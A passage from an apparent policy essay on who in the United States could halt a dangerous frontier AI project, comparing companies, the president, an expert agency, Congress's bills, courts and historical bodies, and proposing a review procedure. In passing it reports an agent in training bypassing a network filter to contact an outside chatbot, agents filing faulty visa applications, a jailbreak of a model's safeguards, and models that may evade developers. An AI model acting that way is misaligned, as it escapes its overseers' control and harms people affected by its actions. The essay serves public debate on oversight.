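In both of those examples, a regulator decides whether the project may restart, but the United States has no regulator with that power. For now the company decides, unless an official can apply an older law to the project. Congress could give the decision to an expert agency, to judges or to an international body, or keep part of the decision for itself.

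### Companies

A developer knows its model best and can stop it fastest. It also earns money from the model and worries about losing its lead. Its board can overrule the managers, but the board answers to investors with the same worries.

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. It wrote in *Path to Astra* that in August it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to concentrate on safety, which the company said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra,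 the Wall Street Journal reported, but had GPT-6.2 Astra on the market in November.

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that nine months later Anthropic nonetheless delayed a model's pretraining, the first big stage of training, by at least six weeks to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment (how closely its behaviour follows its developers' intentions). Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

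Anthropic will start pretraining its next AI model in January instead of November, while continuing small-scale research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and is moving over 100 more. It will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models.

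These pauses show that a frontier company can stop important work for weeks and survive, but they are much weaker evidence that it would stop for a year, or when a competitor was about to overtake it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so at least one competitor did not slow down.

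Anthropic delayed its model voluntarily, which counts in its favour, but nothing obliges it to do so again. Diario TI notes that Amodei describes his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said in September that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. OpenAI has since pointed out the problem that a lab that slows down alone can't tell whether the others are doing the same. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

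### The president and his officials

Officials can compare companies, and they have intelligence about foreign spies that no developer has, but they know less about any single model than the people who trained it. A president also wants things besides safety. Trump sees AI as critical to global competition and as an engine for the stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and the Pentagon wants models for itself. Courts and Congress can overrule a president, but this usually takes months.

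The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Trump's order of 2 June, Executive Order 14409, treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order tells agencies to strengthen their own computer systems and work with developers on security. It also rejects "overly burdensome regulation" that would "stifle this innovation", in the words of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It creates only voluntary reviews and rules out mandatory licensing before a release. Ten days later, Lutnick required licences for two models that were already on the market.

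The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord with Trump and promised to have internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump called these promises "morally binding", so a company that breaks one faces no penalty beyond embarrassment.

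Five days later, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to recommend how to oversee the technology. Clayton says Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026). He is considering making incident reports mandatory. As an example of an incident, he cited 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted to the State Department during tests between May and August. He said officials had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems.

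The administration has reasons for avoiding a licensing law. Besides his worry about foreign rivals, Kupor argues that existing product liability laws already make companies responsible for harm, MeriTalk reported. A defender could add that any technical rule Congress writes this year may be obsolete by next year, whereas an official can respond to the current model.

Officials have kept the power to stop a model while declining to say when they would use it. Emil Michael threatened export controls against companies that don't cooperate, but cooperation is a poor test of danger. A company could resist a demand over a safe model, or comply fully and still have a dangerous one.

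The Cato Institute objects that no statute sets a threshold for such action and that nobody has said which agency judges whether companies keep their commitments. A president could therefore punish a company for a model he considers "too woke" and say he was protecting the public. Cato considers limits on the government as urgent as limits on AI. Its objection applies even when officials mean well, because a developer that wants to comply cannot know what would satisfy them.

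### An expert agency

An agency could employ people who understand the models and build experience from case to case. But its officials would want to avoid blame for a disaster, which might make them too cautious, and the agency would depend on Congress for money. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has some of the expertise, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which also issues export orders and promotes American exports.

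Rasser wants Congress to create a separate AI security review agency that would evaluate every developer's frontier models by the same standard process. It would have emergency powers written for the purpose, enough money, and safeguards against industry influence. He argues that the government should follow a fair procedure even when it has valid evidence of danger, which seems right, since officials can't otherwise show that their evidence was valid. He doesn't assume that the June order was unjustified or retaliatory.

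Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess a model's risks when they start training it and when their own staff start using it, as well as before release. They also report serious incidents.
2. A government agency or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
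3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with nearly the access of an employee, much as supervisors do in banks.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Safety research is exempt, and an agency can extend the wait.
5. An agency blocks training or release when a model passes a capability threshold and its safety hasn't improved to match.

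The fourth principle is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. The waiting period gives researchers time to study a model before it helps build another.

The second principle would fill the largest gap in existing law, which barely covers training and internal use. It also goes further than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, which proposed a power to block or deter deployment and warned against overly broad regulation. However, Amodei gives no figures for the thresholds in his fifth principle, so an agency would have to decide where to set them, which is the hardest question.

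On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. They argue that even a well-aligned AI could escape human control if it became too much smarter than people. They want labs to agree on limits on AI capability that would rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. A lab would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each limit.

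OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its private code.

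Altman and Brockman leave the agreement to the labs and don't say who would verify it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products might also break antitrust law unless the government approved it. Amodei's version is stronger because it would put the decision in law, although he has welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step towards a common one.

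### Capture, delay and abuse

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. One common objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that the leading labs can afford large legal teams and would write the rules to keep others out.

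Amodei would exempt smaller companies, so a startup would pay nothing at first, but the costs would begin just as it became a serious competitor. The agency could reduce this problem by paying for the required tests itself and not letting any developer draft its own thresholds.

Rasser replies that the current system is already captured, because in June one company's unverified claims about another's product determined what the public could use. He is right that a government without an agency can also be captured. An agency could make the problem more lasting, though, because a company that gets favorable rules written can influence hundreds of decisions, rather than the single one it might influence with a phone call.

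Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who would hold the kill switch. Amodei does ask for clear procedures, but he gives little detail about them, and they are the part of his proposal that most needs it.

A second objection is delay. Industry representatives argued that a review longer than the 30 days in Trump's order would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. When competing companies are a few months apart, 90 days matters a lot. An agency could do much of its testing while the company finished its own, and the law could let a release go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. Amodei's waiting period wouldn't delay customers' access to new models, because it restricts only research on later ones.

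Congress could guard against abuse, including the censorship that David Sacks predicts, by listing the harms that justify a halt, such as mass deaths or attacks on power grids. It could also forbid the agency to consider a model's political slant. A dishonest official could still use a cyber danger as a pretext for a halt, so someone he can't fire has to see the evidence.

The agency might also be too weak. thezvi, who supports most of Amodei's ideas, doubts that risk reports and audits would constrain companies, because a company could satisfy the law with a report that revealed little. He adds that labs have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The agency would need the power to reject a bad report and stop the work until it received a better one.

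### Congress and the bills before it

Congress has more public authority to limit a whole industry than any single official does. But it can't manage an emergency, and few of its members know much about any particular model. Because members want to be re-elected, they have a reason to heed public opinion, and a September poll by AP and NORC found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". The president can veto its bills, and courts can strike down its laws.

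Congress could pass a law against a single company. The company would probably argue that it was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes someone without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. TikTok made that argument against the 2024 law forcing its sale, and an appeals court rejected it. Still, a general law setting out how others should decide would be fairer and would also apply to later cases.

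The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, comes closest to supplying the missing power. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office.

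According to PolicyRisk's summary, a provisional order would lapse after about 45 days, and a final one could last up to 90 days and be renewed. A company that broke an order could face penalties of $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could mean ten years in prison.

The bill would also license outside auditors. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that these auditors would judge whether the very largest developers' safety practices were adequate. Other large developers would only have to show that they followed a chosen framework. Congress's own auditors would report each year on whether the licensed auditors were independent of the industry.

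These are useful powers, but a provisional order could last more than twice as long as the June suspension before the Secretary had to make a full finding. The Secretary would still run a department that promotes the industry. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does little to set up the office that would implement it. The bill would also stop states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier developers.

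The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Homeland Security Department the emergency power and require it to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026).

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their bill would also halt work on unreleased models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A president could therefore prolong the halt for years by leaving department jobs unfilled.

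Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate draft on blocking unsafe models would also impose a duty of care on developers and override state AI laws. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal spent September pressing for a vote on their own bill.

All these bills will expire in early January unless Congress passes them first. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will need Trump's signature or enough Republicans to override his veto. In December, AP found no consensus on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state laws.

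### Courts and international bodies

Judges have less to gain from a model than the other possible decision-makers. But they know only what the parties put before them, and they are usually too slow to make the first decision in an emergency. They are better at checking whether someone else had good enough reasons for acting. Higher courts can correct them, and Congress can change the law they apply.

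An international body could restrain rivals that don't trust each other, but it would know only what governments let its inspectors see. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear material and can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a response. A similar body for AI could verify an agreement, but it couldn't halt an American or Chinese project if that country's government objected. Rasser suggests that allies could recognise one another's reviews, which would at least spare developers from repeating the same tests in every country.

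### The Atomic Energy Commission

Anyone who reviews a dangerous AI model will have to see secrets, and the United States has tried several ways to supervise secret work. On 1 January 1947, a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the Army's bomb laboratories, factories and nuclear materials. The president appointed its five members with the Senate's consent. A joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives oversaw the commission, which by law had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

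Civilian control had some early successes. The commissioners discovered that the country had hardly any bombs ready to use, and told Truman in April 1947. In 1948 Truman refused to give the military custody of the weapons, although it obtained most of them over the 1950s.

The joint committee was less successful as a critic of the program it supervised. Its members came to share the program's aims, and few others in Congress knew enough to contradict them. Brien McMahon, its chairman, urged Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, and the committee later pushed for more nuclear power. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

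The commission also hid information unrelated to bomb designs. In a 1947 memo, it ordered that no document on human radiation experiments be released if it "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". An AI agency that can classify its own mistakes will be tempted to do the same.

### The foreign intelligence surveillance court

In 1978 Congress created a court to approve surveillance of suspected spies inside the United States. The chief justice chooses its 11 judges from the ordinary federal courts, and they can read classified evidence. In an emergency the attorney general can start surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days. This would be a good model for AI, because officials could act at once but would have to justify themselves soon afterwards.

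The court normally hears only the government's side. Between 1979 and 2012 it rejected about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications. It was less compliant than that rate suggests, because judges often made officials change an application before approving it. In one three-month period in 2013, about a quarter of the matters before the court involved substantial changes.

Its failures were still serious. From 2006 the court allowed the NSA to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, under a reading of the law that the public didn't know about until Edward Snowden leaked it in 2013. In 2015 an ordinary appeals court, which had heard from opponents of the program, ruled that the law had never allowed the collection.

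The court also approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. An inspector general later found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in them. The judges could have caught some of these if an opposing lawyer had checked the facts. Since 2015 the court has been able to hear from outside lawyers in important cases, and the government has had to publish the court's significant opinions where possible.

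### A procedure for halting a project

An AI procedure could combine the surveillance court's speed with an opponent in the room. The time limits here are only a starting point:

1. A new agency, separate from the Commerce Department and the Pentagon, writes down the harm it fears, its evidence and how much of the harm a halt would prevent. Its staff must have reproduced the finding, or have a credible first-hand report if there is no time.
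2. The agency asks the company to act voluntarily, unless waiting would be dangerous. If the company refuses, the agency can stop the release, use or training of the model for seven days. The order covers no more than the danger requires, and the company receives the evidence with it.
3. Testers who don't work for the developer, a competitor or an agency that uses the model report within five days. They also check whether other available models can do the same thing.
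4. By the seventh day, three judges with security clearances hear the agency, the company and a lawyer representing users. They can extend the order for up to 30 days if its expected benefit exceeds its cost.
5. Either side can appeal to an ordinary federal appeals court. The order stays in force unless that court suspends it. The agency publishes its reasons within a week, leaving out only what would help an attacker or a thief.
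6. The order expires unless the agency returns to the judges with evidence that the danger remains. After 90 days it must also explain itself to committees of both chambers, whose members rotate, and only Congress can make a halt permanent.
7. The government compensates the company for direct losses if the agency ignored the evidence standard or made the order broader than necessary.
8. The first order states what the company must repair and which tests the model must pass. Once it passes, the agency has two days to lift the order or ask the judges to keep it.

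Compensation shouldn't depend on whether the danger turned out to be real. In the earlier example of a test for dangerous models, an alarm justified a halt, even though 98 of the 116 models that set it off were harmless. An agency that had to pay whenever a halted model proved harmless would pay after 84 percent of its justified halts, and would soon stop ordering them.

When a model may be evading its developers, clean test results prove little, so the judges should keep the model off until researchers can explain its behaviour. That could take months, and the judges should renew the order as often as necessary. This makes the halt harder to end, but the judges would at least have to hear the company's case before each renewal.

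Congress can't fully protect the agency's director from the president. The Supreme Court has let Trump dismiss members of agencies that Congress had designed to be independent. The procedure therefore relies on judges with life tenure and an expiry date that takes effect even if no official acts.

The review should also cover the government's own models. A military project could have a faster and more secret review, but its operators shouldn't decide whether it is safe. The reviewing agency would need its own access to incident reports and whistleblowers so that it learns about the dangers it needs to review.

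### The June order under this procedure

Under this procedure, the agency would have obtained Amazon's paper and tried the jailbreak itself on Friday 12 June. If the jailbreak had worked and Anthropic had still declined to restrict Fable 5, the agency could have suspended public access that evening. The reported flaw was in Fable 5's safeguards, so the agency would have had no grounds for including Mythos 5. The NSA's red teams and other defenders could therefore have kept working.

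Anthropic would have received the paper with the order. By 17 June the independent testers would have tried the same phrasing on much harder code and on competing models, addressing the question the two sides still dispute. If the jailbreak gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, the order would have ended by 19 June, 11 days before Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5.

If it unlocked the full abilities of Mythos 5, the judges would probably have kept Fable 5 from the public until the new classifier worked. Customers might have waited as long as they did, or longer. Anthropic would have had no claim to compensation, but it would have known from the first evening which test its classifier had to pass.
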